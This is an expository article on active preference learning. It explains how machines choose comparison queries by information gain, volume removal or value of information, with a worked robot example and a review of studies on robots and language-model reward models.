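# Active preference queries when the answers cannot tell hypotheses apart

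## Learning what a person wants by asking

In active preference learning, a machine learns what a person wants by asking questions that it chooses itself. It usually shows the person two ways of doing a task and asks which they prefer. Researchers have built such systems for medical decisions, robots, film recommendation and, more recently, assistants that run on language models. These systems generally keep a list of hypotheses about what the person wants, assign a probability to each, and update the probabilities after every answer.

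### Reward functions and comparisons

Each candidate account is a reward function, which gives every possible behaviour of the machine a number, higher for behaviour the person likes better. For a robot, a behaviour is a trajectory, which consists of the sequence of states that the robot and its surroundings pass through and the robot's action at each step. In *Learning Preferences for Interactive Autonomy*, Bıyık (2022) defines the reward for a whole trajectory, which need not be the sum of rewards for each step.

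A common simplification is to describe a trajectory $\xi$ by a few measured features $\Phi(\xi)$, such as its speed or its distance from obstacles, and to take the reward as a weighted sum of them, $R(\xi) = \omega \cdot \Phi(\xi)$. Learning what the person wants then means learning the weights $\omega$. *Asking Easy Questions* (Bıyık, Palan and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a household robot that picks up plates from a kitchen table. Households differ on how far the robot should stay from obstacles, whether it should hurry, and whether it should take precautions in case it drops a plate, so no manufacturer can fix the weights in advance.

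Writing a reward function by hand is very hard for complex tasks. A person could instead demonstrate the task by steering the robot through it, but Bıyık explains that steering a robot with many joints takes skill, and that the demonstration reflects the person's clumsiness as well as their wishes.

One could also ask for numbers directly. The classic method is the standard gamble. *Making Rational Decisions using Adaptive Utility Elicitation* (Chajewska, Koller and Parr, 2000) describes its medical form. The interviewer asks whether a person living with a certain health condition would take a pill that cures it with probability $p$ and otherwise kills them painlessly. The interviewer varies $p$ until the answer changes. The value of $p$ at that point is the utility of life with the condition, on a scale where death is 0 and full health is 1. People find such questions hard. Their answers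 are least reliable near the point where they switch, which is the point the interviewer needs to find, and different elicitation techniques give very different results for the same person.

A comparison query requires less from the person than a demonstration does. The person watches two trajectories (some systems show more) and picks the one they prefer. The answer carries little information, because it records only which trajectory the person preferred, whereas a demonstration records an action at every time step.

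### A robot, a cup and a cat

Take a robot that must learn how to carry a cup. It has three hypotheses, each of them one candidate reward function:

- A: fast.
- B: careful, and passing near the cat is fine.
- C: careful, and keep well away from the cat.

Before asking anything, the robot gives A a probability of 1/2 and B and C 1/4 each. These starting probabilities are the prior. Chajewska and colleagues proposed estimating the prior from databases of other patients' utilities that medical centres had already collected. The cup robot's prior might likewise come from records of earlier customers, half of whom wanted speed. A designer with no such records can give each hypothesis the same probability.

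The query set, meaning all the questions the robot can ask, consists of pairs of videos. Each pair shows one fast carry and one slow carry in a room without a cat. The person gives the answer that fits their wishes 90% of the time.

*Learning What to Ask and What to Believe* (Li, Chang and Garcia, 2026) uses a film recommender whose simulated users weigh eight attributes of a film, each with one of ten possible weights. That makes 100 million hypotheses. The logic is the same as with three, but the machine has to approximate sums that could be done by hand in the smaller case.

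### From wishes to answers

To learn from an answer, the machine needs a response model, which gives the probability of that answer under each hypothesis. The simplest response model assumes that the person always picks the option with the higher reward. But people make mistakes, and under this model a single mistake would permanently rule out the true hypothesis.

The standard remedy makes the better option more likely to win the larger its advantage. *Reward Learning with Trees* (2022) is one of many works that adapt a formula which Bradley and Terry published in 1952 for paired comparisons:

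$$P(\xi_1 \text{ preferred to } \xi_2 \mid R) = \frac{e^{\beta R(\xi_1)}}{e^{\beta R(\xi_1)} + e^{\beta R(\xi_2)}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\beta\,[R(\xi_1) - R(\xi_2)]}}$$

Extended to more than two options, the formula goes by the name of the Boltzmann or softmax model. Only the difference in reward matters. With $\beta = 1$, a difference of zero gives a coin toss, a difference of 1 gives the better option a 73% chance, and a difference of 3 gives it 95%. The number $\beta$ sets how reliable the person is: near zero the answers are almost random, and for large $\beta$ the better option almost always wins. (The literature is untidy here. Bıyık and colleagues multiply the rewards by a "temperature", while Li and colleagues divide by one. Theirs is 0.1, so an advantage of 0.1 in a film's score already gives the 73%.)

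A cruder model fixes the error rate, regardless of the size of the advantage. *A POMDP Formulation of Preference Elicitation Problems* (Boutilier, 2002) uses one probability for a mistaken yes and another for a mistaken no. The cup example also fixes the error rate, at 10% for either mistake. This rate corresponds to a reward difference of about 2.2 in the Bradley–Terry formula at $\beta = 1$.

### The first update

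Bayes' rule combines the prior with the response model. For each hypothesis $h$, multiply its probability before the answer by the probability of that answer under $h$, then divide by the total so that the results add up to one:

$$P(h \mid \text{answer}) = \frac{P(\text{answer} \mid h)\,P(h)}{\sum_{h'} P(\text{answer} \mid h')\,P(h')}$$

Suppose the robot shows its first pair of videos and the person picks the slow one. Someone who wants care would pick it with probability 0.9, while someone who wants speed would pick it only by mistake, with probability 0.1.

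| Hypothesis | Prior | Probability of "slow" | Product | Belief after "slow" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: fast | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.050 | 0.10 |
| B: careful, near the cat is fine | 0.25 | 0.90 | 0.225 | 0.45 |
| C: careful, away from the cat | 0.25 | 0.90 | 0.225 | 0.45 |

The products add up to 0.5, which is the probability the robot gave to the answer "slow" before asking. Dividing each product by 0.5 gives the last column. After this one answer, A has fallen from 0.50 to 0.10, while B and C have risen together from 0.25 to 0.45 each. If the person had picked the fast video, A would have risen to 0.90, and B and C would have fallen together to 0.05 each.

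The beliefs after one answer serve as the prior for the next. In *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs Allow* (2026), for instance, an assistant recommends flights without knowing the user's preferences for departure time, duration, stops and price. In each round it sees which of three flights the user likes best, then uses its revised beliefs to make the next recommendation. Chaining updates in this simple way assumes that the answers are independent of each other given the reward function, as *A Generalized Acquisition Function for Preference-based Reward Learning* (2024) states explicitly. A person who repeats an earlier choice just to seem consistent would violate that assumption.

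### Measuring uncertainty in bits

Shannon entropy puts the remaining uncertainty into one number:

$$H = -\sum_h P(h)\,\log_2 P(h)$$

Entropy is measured in bits when the logarithms are base 2. Certainty has an entropy of zero, two equally likely hypotheses have one bit, and four have two bits. The robot's prior of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4 has 1.5 bits. For this prior, that is also the average number of questions the robot would need if it could ask any yes-or-no question and always got a correct answer. It would first ask "is it A?" and be done half the time. Otherwise it would ask "is it B?" and be done after two questions.

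After "slow" the entropy is about 1.37 bits, and after "fast" it would have been about 0.57. "Slow" hardly lowers the entropy, even though it changes every belief a lot, because most of the remaining uncertainty is between B and C. The information gain of the query is the fall in entropy that the robot should expect before it hears the answer, averaged over the possible answers.

### Why the machine picks its own questions

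Drawing questions at random is the simplest policy, but it wastes some of them. *Active Preference-Based Gaussian Process Regression for Reward Learning* (2020) puts the yield of a pairwise comparison at only 1 bit, and a noisy answer yields less. Singling out one of 100 million equally likely hypotheses takes more than 26 bits, so it would take 27 questions even if every answer were correct and split the remaining hypotheses exactly in half. Users in Li and colleagues' film task answer ten questions, out of 190 possible pairs of films. A random draw will use some of those ten on pairs whose order the earlier answers have nearly settled.

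Chajewska and colleagues observed that fatigue also limits the number of questions a person can be asked, and that few people would use a decision tool that required an interview of several hours. Boutilier added that much of a person's utility function may be irrelevant to the decision at hand, so asking about those parts takes effort without improving the decision.

Li and colleagues tested how much the choice of questions matters by training copies of Llama-3.1-8B, a small open language model, to imitate a Bayesian program that asks questions and updates its beliefs. For some copies the program asked the question with the highest expected information gain, and for others it asked at random. The copies trained with the well-chosen questions had higher success rates on all three tasks, by 42 percentage points for working out hidden logic circuits from 18 tests, 17 points for recommending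 the user's best unseen film after ten comparisons, and 20.5 points for guessing a secret word within three attempts. Only the film task concerns preferences, and its simulated users never err, so the results measure learning per question but don't show how well the method works with real people.

Capable language models do not choose questions well unaided, either. *BED-LLM* (Choudhury, Williamson and colleagues, 2025) tested models on 20 Questions, in which the player identifies a hidden animal, celebrity or object by asking yes-or-no questions. In one version, the model asked whatever it thought best. In the other, a procedure listed hypotheses that fitted the answers so far, had the model propose candidate questions, and computed the expected information gain of each. The paper's example of a useless question is asking whether a person was born in the 19th century when you already know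 they were born in the 20th. The procedure raised the success rate by 37.4 percentage points on average. For GPT-4o guessing animals, the rate rose from 45% to 93%.

### A short history

The idea of choosing questions by how much information they are expected to yield comes from statistics. Statisticians had methods for designing good experiments before they began using prior probabilities. In 1956 Dennis Lindley proposed judging an experiment by its expected gain in Shannon information, a proposal that the review *Optimal experimental design* (2024) describes as influential. His measure suited a scientist whose purpose, as *Bayesian Adaptive Exploration* puts it, is "simply to gain knowledge about a phenomenon". It requires a prior and a model of the outcomes, and *Modern Bayesian Experimental Design* (2023) still starts from both. The mathematics is the same when a person replaces the phenomenon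 and a query replaces the experiment.

Preference elicitation developed separately, from work on helping people make decisions. Chajewska and colleagues studied prenatal testing. The available tests could detect a chromosomal abnormality but raised the risk of miscarriage, so whether to take one depended heavily on how the woman felt about each outcome. Clinical practice nevertheless recommended testing to all women over 35. Asking each woman about every outcome was impractical, since more than 70 remained after the researchers removed the impossible and very rare ones. Instead, they put a prior over her utilities and at each step asked the question with the highest value of information, meaning the one whose answer they expected to improve the decision most. Two years later Boutilier added noisy answers and a penalty for every question, and planned whole sequences of questions instead of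 one at a time.

Robotics researchers took up both lines of work. Bıyık and colleagues chose comparison queries by information gain and tested them with 15 people on simulated tasks and 12 people on tasks with a physical robot arm. In his thesis, Bıyık reported applications ranging from simulated driving to leg exoskeletons, whose wearers compare ways of walking.

With language models, the hypotheses no longer have to be lists of weights. In a second experiment by Choudhury and colleagues, each hypothesis is a paragraph about a user's taste in films, and the model can ask five multiple-choice questions to find out which paragraph fits. Li and colleagues instead trained the questioning into the model itself. Their model writes down its estimate of the user's weights before each new question. On average, the film it recommended was a tenth of the way down the user's own ranking, compared with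 about halfway for the untrained model's pick.

Lindley's scientist asked questions to gain information, while the prenatal clinic asked them to make a decision, and the same difference arises with the new assistants. In *On Open-Ended Information Seeking for Information Elicitation Agents*, De Lima and Yang (2026) imagine a recruiter who can ask a candidate whether they would relocate or whether they prefer coffee to tea. Either answer can provide exactly one bit of information, but only the answer about relocating helps much in filling the job.

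## Choosing the question with the largest information gain

Under Lindley's criterion, the machine computes the information gain of each query in the query set and asks the one with the largest gain. The calculation needs only the current beliefs and the response model, and ignores what the machine will do with the knowledge. Houlsby, Huszár and colleagues (2011), in *Bayesian Active Learning for Classification and Preference Learning*, count that as an advantage when a designer does not know which decisions the machine will face or how bad each mistake would be.

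### Two forms of the same quantity

Let $h$ stand for a hypothesis, $Q$ for a query and $y$ for the answer. The first form is the definition itself, the entropy of the hypotheses before the answer minus the average entropy afterwards:

$$I(h; y \mid Q) = H(h) - \sum_y P(y \mid Q)\, H(h \mid y, Q)$$

The two possible answers for the cup robot's first pair of videos are equally likely. The entropy is 1.5 bits before the answer and averages 0.969 bits after it, so the information gain is 0.531 bits.

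The other form works with the entropy of the answer instead:

$$I(h; y \mid Q) = H(y \mid Q) - \sum_h P(h)\, H(y \mid h, Q)$$

The first term measures how unpredictable the answer is to the robot, and the second measures how unpredictable it would be to someone who already knew what the person wants. In the cup example, the robot expects "slow" and "fast" with equal probability, so the first term is 1 bit. Someone who knew the true hypothesis would still expect a 10% chance of a mistake, so the second term is the entropy of a 90/10 answer, which is 0.469 bits. The difference is again 0.531 bits.

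The two forms agree because of Bayes' rule, which can be written as

$$\frac{P(h \mid y, Q)}{P(h)} = \frac{P(y \mid h, Q)}{P(y \mid Q)}$$

If we take the logarithm of both sides and average over every pair of hypothesis and answer, weighted by its probability, the left side becomes the first form and the right side the second.

The second form usually takes much less computation. With the first, the machine has to compute new beliefs for every possible answer to every candidate query. In the film task described earlier, which has 190 possible pairs and two answers to each, choosing one question would take 380 updates over 100 million hypotheses. The second form uses only the current beliefs, and for a comparison it involves only the entropy of a two-way answer. Houlsby and colleagues used it to choose questions for Gaussian processes, which are probability distributions over whole functions.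 Such a model has infinitely many parameters, so the first form is not well defined. They named the method Bayesian active learning by disagreement, or BALD, because it picks questions on which individual hypotheses make confident predictions that contradict each other.

### When the gain is zero

Rearranging the second form shows when a question is worthless:

$$I(h; y \mid Q) = \sum_h P(h) \sum_y P(y \mid h, Q)\, \log_2 \frac{P(y \mid h, Q)}{P(y \mid Q)}$$

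The inner sum is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. Here it compares one hypothesis's prediction with the average prediction of all hypotheses. It is never negative, and it is zero only if the two predictions are identical. The information gain is therefore zero exactly when all hypotheses with nonzero probability give the same distribution over answers.

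The cup robot's information gain falls quickly toward zero. After one "slow", the robot expects "slow" for the next pair with probability 0.82. The entropy of that answer is 0.680 bits, and subtracting 0.469 leaves a gain of 0.211 bits. After a second "slow", the gain is only 0.030 bits, because hypothesis A is nearly ruled out and B and C make the same prediction for every pair in the query set. If A were ruled out completely, the gain would be zero, although the robot would still have a full bit of uncertainty about the cat.

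### Questions with unpredictable answers

A simpler rule, called uncertainty sampling, is to ask the question whose answer the machine is least able to predict. This rule keeps only the first term of the second form above.

Sometimes that does no harm. Houlsby and colleagues explain that statisticians proposed the rule, as maximum entropy sampling, for problems where every measurement is equally noisy. The second term is then the same for every query and can't affect the ranking. This holds in the cup example as long as the robot shows one fast and one slow carry, because the error rate is always 10%. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, however, answers are noisier when the two behaviours are closer in reward, so the second term can differ between queries.

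Suppose the query set also contained a pair of identical videos of a slow carry. The person could only pick one at random, so the answer would have an entropy of 1 bit but give no information about what they want. After the first "slow" answer, uncertainty sampling would still choose this pair, because the answer to another fast-or-slow pair has an entropy of only 0.680 bits. Houlsby and colleagues cite toy demonstrations of the same failure in classification, where uncertainty sampling repeatedly chooses cases with very noisy labels.

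### Volume removal

Robotics researchers long preferred another criterion, which Dorsa Sadigh and colleagues applied to preference learning in 2017. Before the final division in Bayes' rule, the products for the hypotheses add up to less than one. The missing part is the "volume" that the answer has removed. In the cup robot's first update the products added up to 0.5, so the answer removed half the volume. The criterion selects the query with the largest expected removal:

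$$V(Q) = \sum_y P(y \mid Q)\,\bigl[1 - P(y \mid Q)\bigr] = 1 - \sum_y P(y \mid Q)^2$$

Bıyık and colleagues proved that showing the same behaviour several times is a global optimum of this criterion. Their argument is short. A query with $K$ options has $K$ answer probabilities, which add up to one. The sum of their squares is smallest when they are all equal to $1/K$, and it is then also $1/K$, so no query can score above $1 - 1/K$. Now show the same trajectory $K$ times. Under every hypothesis the person picks each copy with probability $1/K$, and the query reaches the maximum. (The printed proof averages the squares over the hypotheses where the formula above squares the averages. The bound holds either way.)

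For a choice between two options, $V$ equals $2p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the probability of the first option. That number rises and falls with the entropy of the answer. Volume removal therefore ranks two-way comparisons in exactly the same order as uncertainty sampling, and has the same flaw. After the first "slow", the cup robot's scores would be:

| Query | Entropy of the answer | Volume removed | Information gain |
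|---|---|---|---|
| A fast and a slow carry | 0.680 | 0.295 | 0.211 |
| The same slow carry twice | 1.000 | 0.500 | 0.000 |

Volume removal had nevertheless worked well in earlier experiments. Bıyık and colleagues attribute this to the optimisation problem's many local optima. The software usually stops at one of them before it reaches the useless global optimum, and the query it finds may well be informative.

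Volume removal does not separate hard questions from easy ones, even when the options differ. Bıyık and colleagues compare two queries. In the hard one, the person is equally likely to pick either option under every hypothesis. In the easy one, half of the hypotheses make the first option almost certain and the other half make the second almost certain. Before the answer, each option has a probability of 1/2 in both queries, so volume removal scores the queries equally. The information gain is 1 − 1 = 0 bits for the hard query and nearly 1 − 0 = 1 bit for the easy one.

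*Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback* (Bıyık, Losey and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a self-driving car learning how fast its passenger likes to merge. The car considers every speed from 20 to 30 mph equally likely. It could ask whether the passenger would rather merge at 24.9 or 25.1 mph, which splits the range in half, but the passenger couldn't tell the options apart. Suppose the reward falls by 1 for every mph away from the ideal speed, and answers follow the Bradley–Terry formula with $\beta = 1$. The question then has an information gain of about 0.007 bits. Asking about 20 or 30 mph splits the range at the same point but has a gain of about 0.76 bits, because most passengers will have a clear preference.

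### Tests with simulated users and with people

Bıyık and colleagues compared information gain with volume removal on four simulated tasks: an abstract dynamical system, a car in traffic, a robot that tosses objects into baskets, and a Fetch robot arm that reaches past obstacles. For each task, they drew the reward weights of 100 simulated users at random. To keep the search manageable, the program chose from 500,000 pairs of trajectories generated in advance with random actions. They measured how closely the direction of the learned weights matched that of the true ones. Learning was faster with information gain on all four tasks. The simulated users also made fewer mistakes than with volume removal, especially in the early questions, but only slightly fewer than with randomly chosen questions.

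The researchers then recruited 15 people for the car and tossing simulations and 12 for a real Fetch robot. Each participant answered 30 questions per task, 15 from each criterion in random order, without knowing which criterion had produced each one. After each question, they rated how easy the choice was on a seven-point scale and said whether they could tell the options apart. They rated the information-gain questions as easier on all three tasks. Volume removal produced several pairs that people couldn't distinguish, and the difference between the criteria was statistically significant in the two simulations. At the end of the simulated tasks, participants watched one trajectory optimised for each set of learned weights, and on average they preferred the one from information gain.

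These results are good evidence against volume removal. They are weaker evidence for choosing questions by information gain in general, because the human studies did not include randomly chosen questions for comparison.

### Letting people say "About Equal"

People often have no clear preference between two behaviours, and forcing them to choose produces noise. Bıyık and colleagues therefore also tested a third answer, "About Equal". Their response model adds a number $\delta$, the smallest difference in reward that the person can perceive:

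$$P(\xi_1) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{\,\delta - [R(\xi_1) - R(\xi_2)]}}, \qquad P(\text{equal}) = \left(e^{2\delta} - 1\right) P(\xi_1)\,P(\xi_2)$$

The formula for $\xi_2$ is the same with the two rewards exchanged. With $\delta = 0$, the third answer has probability zero and the formula reduces to Bradley–Terry. With $\delta = 1$, the value in the experiments, a person faced with two equally good options says "About Equal" 46% of the time and picks each option 27% of the time. If one option is better by 3, they pick it 88% of the time, call the two equal 10% of the time, and pick the worse one 2% of the time. Without the third answer, they would pick the worse one 5% of the time.

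In the simulations, the third answer reduced mistakes and sped up learning with both criteria. It also fixed the worst fault of volume removal, since a pair of identical trajectories was no longer a global optimum. Learning was still faster with information gain.

Besides reducing mistakes, the "About Equal" option provides information when some hypotheses predict a clear preference and others don't. Discarding these answers slowed learning on three of the four tasks and hardly changed it on the abstract one. The robot also doesn't need to know the user's threshold $\delta$ in advance. With simulated users whose thresholds varied between 0 and 2, it treated $\delta$ as another unknown and still learned faster than with forced choices. These results all come from simulation, since the human participants had only the two-way choice.

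### One question at a time

Maximising information gain for the next question is a one-step rule that ignores the questions that could follow. Finding the best sequence of questions is computationally intractable in general, so researchers want to know how much worse the one-step rule performs.

Bıyık and colleagues claim that a greedy sequence of questions is guaranteed to gain a fraction $1 - \epsilon$ of the information in the best sequence if the greedy sequence is $\ln(1/\epsilon)$ times as long. Three times as many questions would therefore gain 95% of the information. Their proof relies on a 1978 theorem by Nemhauser, Wolsey and Fisher about picking sets of items with diminishing returns. Information gain does have diminishing returns on average, provided that the answers are independent given the reward function.

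But the 1978 theorem concerns a set of items chosen in advance, whereas the robot picks each question after hearing the previous answer. Diminishing returns can then fail after a particular answer. In the cup example, after one "slow", another pair has a gain of 0.211 bits. If the person now answers "fast", the two answers cancel out, the beliefs return to the prior, and the gain of the next pair rises to 0.531 bits. The theorem therefore doesn't by itself cover adaptive questioning. (The stopping theorem in the same paper also relies on diminishing returns.) Houlsby and colleagues cite other work in which greedy choice comes close to the best possible, so the practice may well be sound even though this theorem doesn't prove it.

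Any such guarantee is also only relative to the best sequence of available questions. If none of those questions can separate B from C, a greedy robot can match that sequence and still learn nothing about the cat.

### Estimating the gain from samples

With three hypotheses the robot can compute the gain exactly. When the hypotheses are all possible settings of several continuous weights, the sum becomes an integral that has no simple solution. Bıyık and colleagues instead draw $M$ hypotheses $h_1, \dots, h_M$ at random according to the current beliefs and use the approximation

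$$I(h; y \mid Q) \approx \frac{1}{M} \sum_y \sum_{m=1}^{M} P(y \mid h_m, Q)\, \log_2 \frac{M\,P(y \mid h_m, Q)}{\sum_{m'} P(y \mid h_{m'}, Q)}$$

The information gain calculation used 100 samples. Its computing time grows with the number of samples in the same way as for volume removal, so the better criterion takes about as long to compute.

In the cup example, the samples A, A, B and C would give the exact information gain, 0.531 bits. But one time in sixteen, four random samples from the prior would include no A. The estimated gain would then be zero, because B and C make the same prediction for every pair of videos. A larger sample makes this error rare.

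Sampling is difficult with neural networks because a network's hypotheses are all the possible settings of its thousands or billions of parameters, and nobody can draw exact samples from the beliefs over them. The usual substitute is an ensemble of several networks, trained on the same answers from different random starting points, with each network treated as one sample. Dropout is an alternative that takes less compute. It uses a single network, which makes its prediction many times with a different random part switched off each time.

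In *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences*, Zhou and Biyik (2026) train a small network briefly, identify 200 directions in which its parameters moved during training, and maintain a Gaussian distribution over positions along those directions. The program updates this distribution after every answer and can draw as many samples from it as it needs. They compared the method with an ensemble, dropout and two other approximations on 12 simulated control tasks, with 60 chosen questions per run.

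The benefit of choosing the questions depended on the approximation. Averaged over the 12 tasks, choosing by information gain clearly beat random questions for the ensemble and beat them by less for two other methods. The difference was not statistically significant for dropout or for the new method. Choosing by the entropy of the answer, or by how often the sampled networks disagreed about the winner, did worse than information gain overall. When the labels came from a crowd of human annotators instead of a simulated user, no method learned better from chosen questions than from random ones. Zhou and Biyik suspect that the annotators wanted different things, which a model of one person cannot represent.

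### Disagreement without information

An ensemble can disagree about a question whose answer would provide almost no information, especially when disagreement is measured by counting votes. *Benchmarks and Algorithms for Offline Preference-Based Reward Learning* (Shin, Dragan and Brown, 2023) describes a common disagreement score, $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the fraction of networks that predict a win for the first option. Suppose half the networks give the first option a 0.49 probability of winning and the other half give it 0.51. The vote is split evenly, so the score is at its maximum, but every network predicts nearly a coin toss and the information gain is about 0.0003 bits.

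Vote counting can still work well. Shin and colleagues found that ensemble disagreement outperformed the alternatives, including information gain, on their own robot benchmarks. *Uncertainty Quantification for Machine Learning* (2025) reports that active learning for classification gained most from a measure of disagreement about the predicted label. This is probably because most items in a classification task have one right label, so a split vote seldom means that the answer itself is random. Answers are random much more often when people compare two nearly equal behaviours.

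Using the full formula removes the vote-counting error, but the result still depends on the quality of the ensemble. Five networks that have seen no answers about a certain kind of behaviour might disagree only because of their random starting points, with three giving the first option a probability of 0.9 and two giving it 0.1. The formula then yields 0.51 bits, nearly as much as the cup robot's first question. If the person in fact has no preference, their answer is a coin toss that will favour whichever networks happened to predict it. Only a longer run of answers could show that both groups were wrong.

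Such disagreement is common in practice. In *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025), ten reward models trained in the same way on the same comparisons still disagreed about the same pairs of responses. The paper interprets this as meaningful variation in what the models had learned. The disagreement shows that the data allowed the models to differ, but finding out whether another answer would resolve it requires asking for one and retraining. *RewardUQ* (2026), which compared common ways to estimate the uncertainty of reward models, found that model size and initialization mattered most for performance.

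Choosing the query with the largest estimated gain makes the problem worse. Even if the true gain is zero for every query, random differences between the networks will produce small positive estimates, and a program that searches 500,000 candidates will pick the query whose estimate has the largest error.

### Comparisons for language models

Developers of assistants train reward models on comparisons between responses. A reward model takes a prompt and a response and outputs a number, which is used to train the assistant. Since every label costs money, several groups have tried to select the most useful pairs of responses to label.

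The most encouraging result comes from Shen, Sun and Ton (2025), in *Reviving The Classics*. They tested eight selection rules with three language models of 2 to 8 billion parameters and two datasets, using an existing reward model in place of human annotators. The best and most stable rules came from classical experimental design. These rules treat everything except the last layer of the reward model as fixed, so that the reward is a weighted sum of the features $\Phi$ which that layer receives. They then choose the set of pairs that maximises the determinant of

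$$\sum_i \left(\Phi_{i,1} - \Phi_{i,2}\right)\left(\Phi_{i,1} - \Phi_{i,2}\right)^{\top} p_i\,(1 - p_i)$$

where $p_i$ is the predicted probability that the first response of pair $i$ wins. The factor $p_i(1-p_i)$ rewards unpredictable answers, as uncertainty sampling does. The difference in features guards against its flaw, because two identical responses contribute nothing.

The rule is closely related to information gain. If the beliefs about the last layer's weights are Gaussian, their entropy depends on the determinant of their covariance matrix. Maximising the expression above, with the earlier comparisons included in the sum, approximately minimises that entropy. The rule beat a version of BALD that represented uncertainty about the whole network. Shen and colleagues suggest that fixing the earlier layers makes the method more robust. Fixing them also makes the method depend on good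 features, and the survey *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) notes that the quality of such approximations has not been fully studied for deep reward models.

Seeking uncertainty alone worked less well in *ActiveUltraFeedback* (Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues, 2026). Thirty language models wrote responses to each prompt, a selection rule picked two of them, and another language model judged which was better. One rule, InfoMax, picked the pair for which an ensemble was least certain of the probability that one response would beat the other. Reward models trained on its pairs improved by 0.297 on a standard benchmark, against 0.278 for random pairs, a difference below the paper's threshold for significance. Assistants trained directly on the pairs improved by an average of 0.016 with InfoMax and 0.046 with random pairs. With two new rules that looked for large gaps in quality,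 they improved by 0.120 and 0.127. A pair with an obvious winner gives the assistant a clear example to imitate and one to avoid, even though it may provide little information about the judge's taste.

InfoMax can also make a question look informative when it isn't, because it computes upper and lower bounds for each response's reward separately before combining them. Suppose an ensemble has two networks, and one gives both responses a reward of 0 while the other gives both a reward of 4. Each response then has a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 2. With bounds one standard deviation from the mean, the first response's estimated chance of winning ranges from 2% to 98%. But comparisons depend only on differences in reward, so both networks give each response a 50% chance of winning. No answer could tell the networks apart, and the information gain is zero. Melikidze and colleagues build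 their ensemble on a shared, frozen language model, which may keep such offsets between networks small.

Other scores have different weaknesses. *ActiveDPO* (2025) selects pairs by how much they would change the model's parameters. Longer responses tend to cause larger changes regardless of how informative they are, so the method must normalise its raw score to remove the bias towards them.

In *Random Is Hard to Beat*, Oh, Lee and colleagues (2026) trained models of up to 7 billion parameters on fresh comparisons between the models' own responses. They found no significant advantage in win rate for active selection over random pairs, although each cycle of active selection took about 20 times as long. Active selection prevented some collapses in general ability with one of the weaker models. The result is a warning that active selection may not be worth the extra time, but it doesn't test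 information gain. The rule they studied picks the prompts on which the model's own responses are most varied, then the pairs with the largest predicted difference in reward. A model can write very varied responses to a prompt even when it can already predict which of them the person will prefer.

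## Choosing the question by its value for a decision

Information gain weights every bit equally, whether or not the machine will act on it. In their work on prenatal testing, Chajewska and colleagues instead scored each question by how much its answer could improve the decision.

### Value of information

Let $a$ stand for an action and $u(a,h)$ for its reward under hypothesis $h$. Without another answer, the machine would take the action with the highest expected reward, which is worth

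$$V_0 = \max_a \sum_h P(h)\,u(a,h)$$

After an answer $y$ the machine has new beliefs and may prefer a different action. The value of information is the expected value of the best action after the answer, minus the value of the best action now:

$$\mathrm{VOI}(Q) = \sum_y P(y \mid Q)\,\max_a \sum_h P(h \mid y, Q)\,u(a,h) \;-\; V_0$$

It is never negative, because the machine could always ignore the answer and do what it would have done anyway.

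The value of perfect information is what the machine would gain on average if someone simply revealed the true hypothesis:

$$\mathrm{VPI} = \sum_h P(h)\,\max_a u(a,h) \;-\; V_0$$

No question or series of questions can be worth more than knowing which hypothesis is true, since a machine with that knowledge can do anything that a machine with only some answers can do.

Both values are measured in units of reward, so a designer can compare them with the reward lost by asking. Values measured in bits don't allow this comparison. Boutilier noted that a machine can safely ignore information when the burden of getting it outweighs the benefit. *Proactive Service Agents* (Tang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) applies the same logic to assistants that run on language models. Its agent chooses at each moment between staying silent, asking, assisting and acting, and it asks only when the question's effect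 on later decisions makes asking the best option.

### The robot in a home with a cat

Suppose the answers to the cup robot's earlier questions have nearly ruled out A (fast), leaving B and C with probability 1/2 each. The robot now works in a home with a cat and can carry the cup by a near route, which passes the cat, or by a wide route around it. The near route is worth 10 under B and 0 under C, and the wide route is worth 8 under both.

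The near route has an expected reward of 5, so the robot takes the wide route and gets 8. If it knew that B was true, it would take the near route and get 10. If it knew that C was true, it would still take the wide route and get 8. Perfect information would therefore raise the expected reward from 8 to 9, so it is worth 1.

Every video without a cat has a value of 0 because B and C predict the same answer to it. After hearing that answer, the robot would still assign B and C a probability of 1/2 each and would still take the wide route.

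Suppose the robot can ask whether it may pass near the cat, and the person's answer is right 90% of the time. After "yes", B has a probability of 0.9 and the near route is worth 9, so the robot switches to it. After "no", it keeps to the wide route and gets 8. The two answers are equally likely, so the robot expects 8.5 if it asks. Without asking it would get 8, so the question is worth 0.5.

The robot switches only if the probability of B rises above 0.8. If the person's answers were right only 75% of the time, a "yes" would raise the probability of B to 0.75 and the near route's expected value to 7.5, which is still less than 8. A single question would then be worth nothing, although two such answers together could change the decision.

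| Question | Information gain (bits) | Value in a home with a cat | Value in a home without a cat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast or slow carry, no cat in the video | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| May I pass near the cat? (90% accurate) | 0.531 | 0.5 | 0 |
| May I pass near the cat? (75% accurate) | 0.189 | 0 | 0 |

### Zero gain implies zero value

The first row of the table follows from a general rule that a query with zero information gain has zero value for a decision. With zero information gain, all hypotheses with nonzero probability give the same distribution over answers, so $P(y \mid h, Q) = P(y \mid Q)$. Bayes' rule then gives $P(h \mid y, Q) = P(h)$ for every answer that can occur. The best action after each answer is therefore the best action now, with the same expected reward $V_0$. The average over answers is also $V_0$, so the query's value, which is that average minus $V_0$, is zero. This holds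 whatever the actions and their rewards are, so it applies to every decision the machine might face.

A question can tell hypotheses apart without changing the decision, as the last column shows. In a home without a cat, B and C both lead to a slow carry by the shortest route. An accurate answer about the cat would teach the robot something true about the person but wouldn't change how it carries the cup.

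A very small information gain can still matter if the stakes are high. If the hypotheses disagree about any action's reward by at most $R$, a question with a gain of $I$ bits is worth at most about $R\sqrt{0.35\,I}$. This follows from Pinsker's inequality, which limits how far an answer can move the beliefs on average. In the cat home $R$ is 10, so a gain of 0.0001 bits caps the value at about 0.06. If $R$ were a million, the same gain would cap it at nearly 6,000.

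### Asking about options the person could have

Computing the value of information takes a lot of computation, because the machine has to find the best action again for every possible answer to every candidate question. *Optimal Bayesian Recommendation Sets and Myopically Optimal Choice Query Sets* (Viappiani and Boutilier, 2010) provides a shortcut for choice queries, in which the person picks their favourite from a set of $k$ options.

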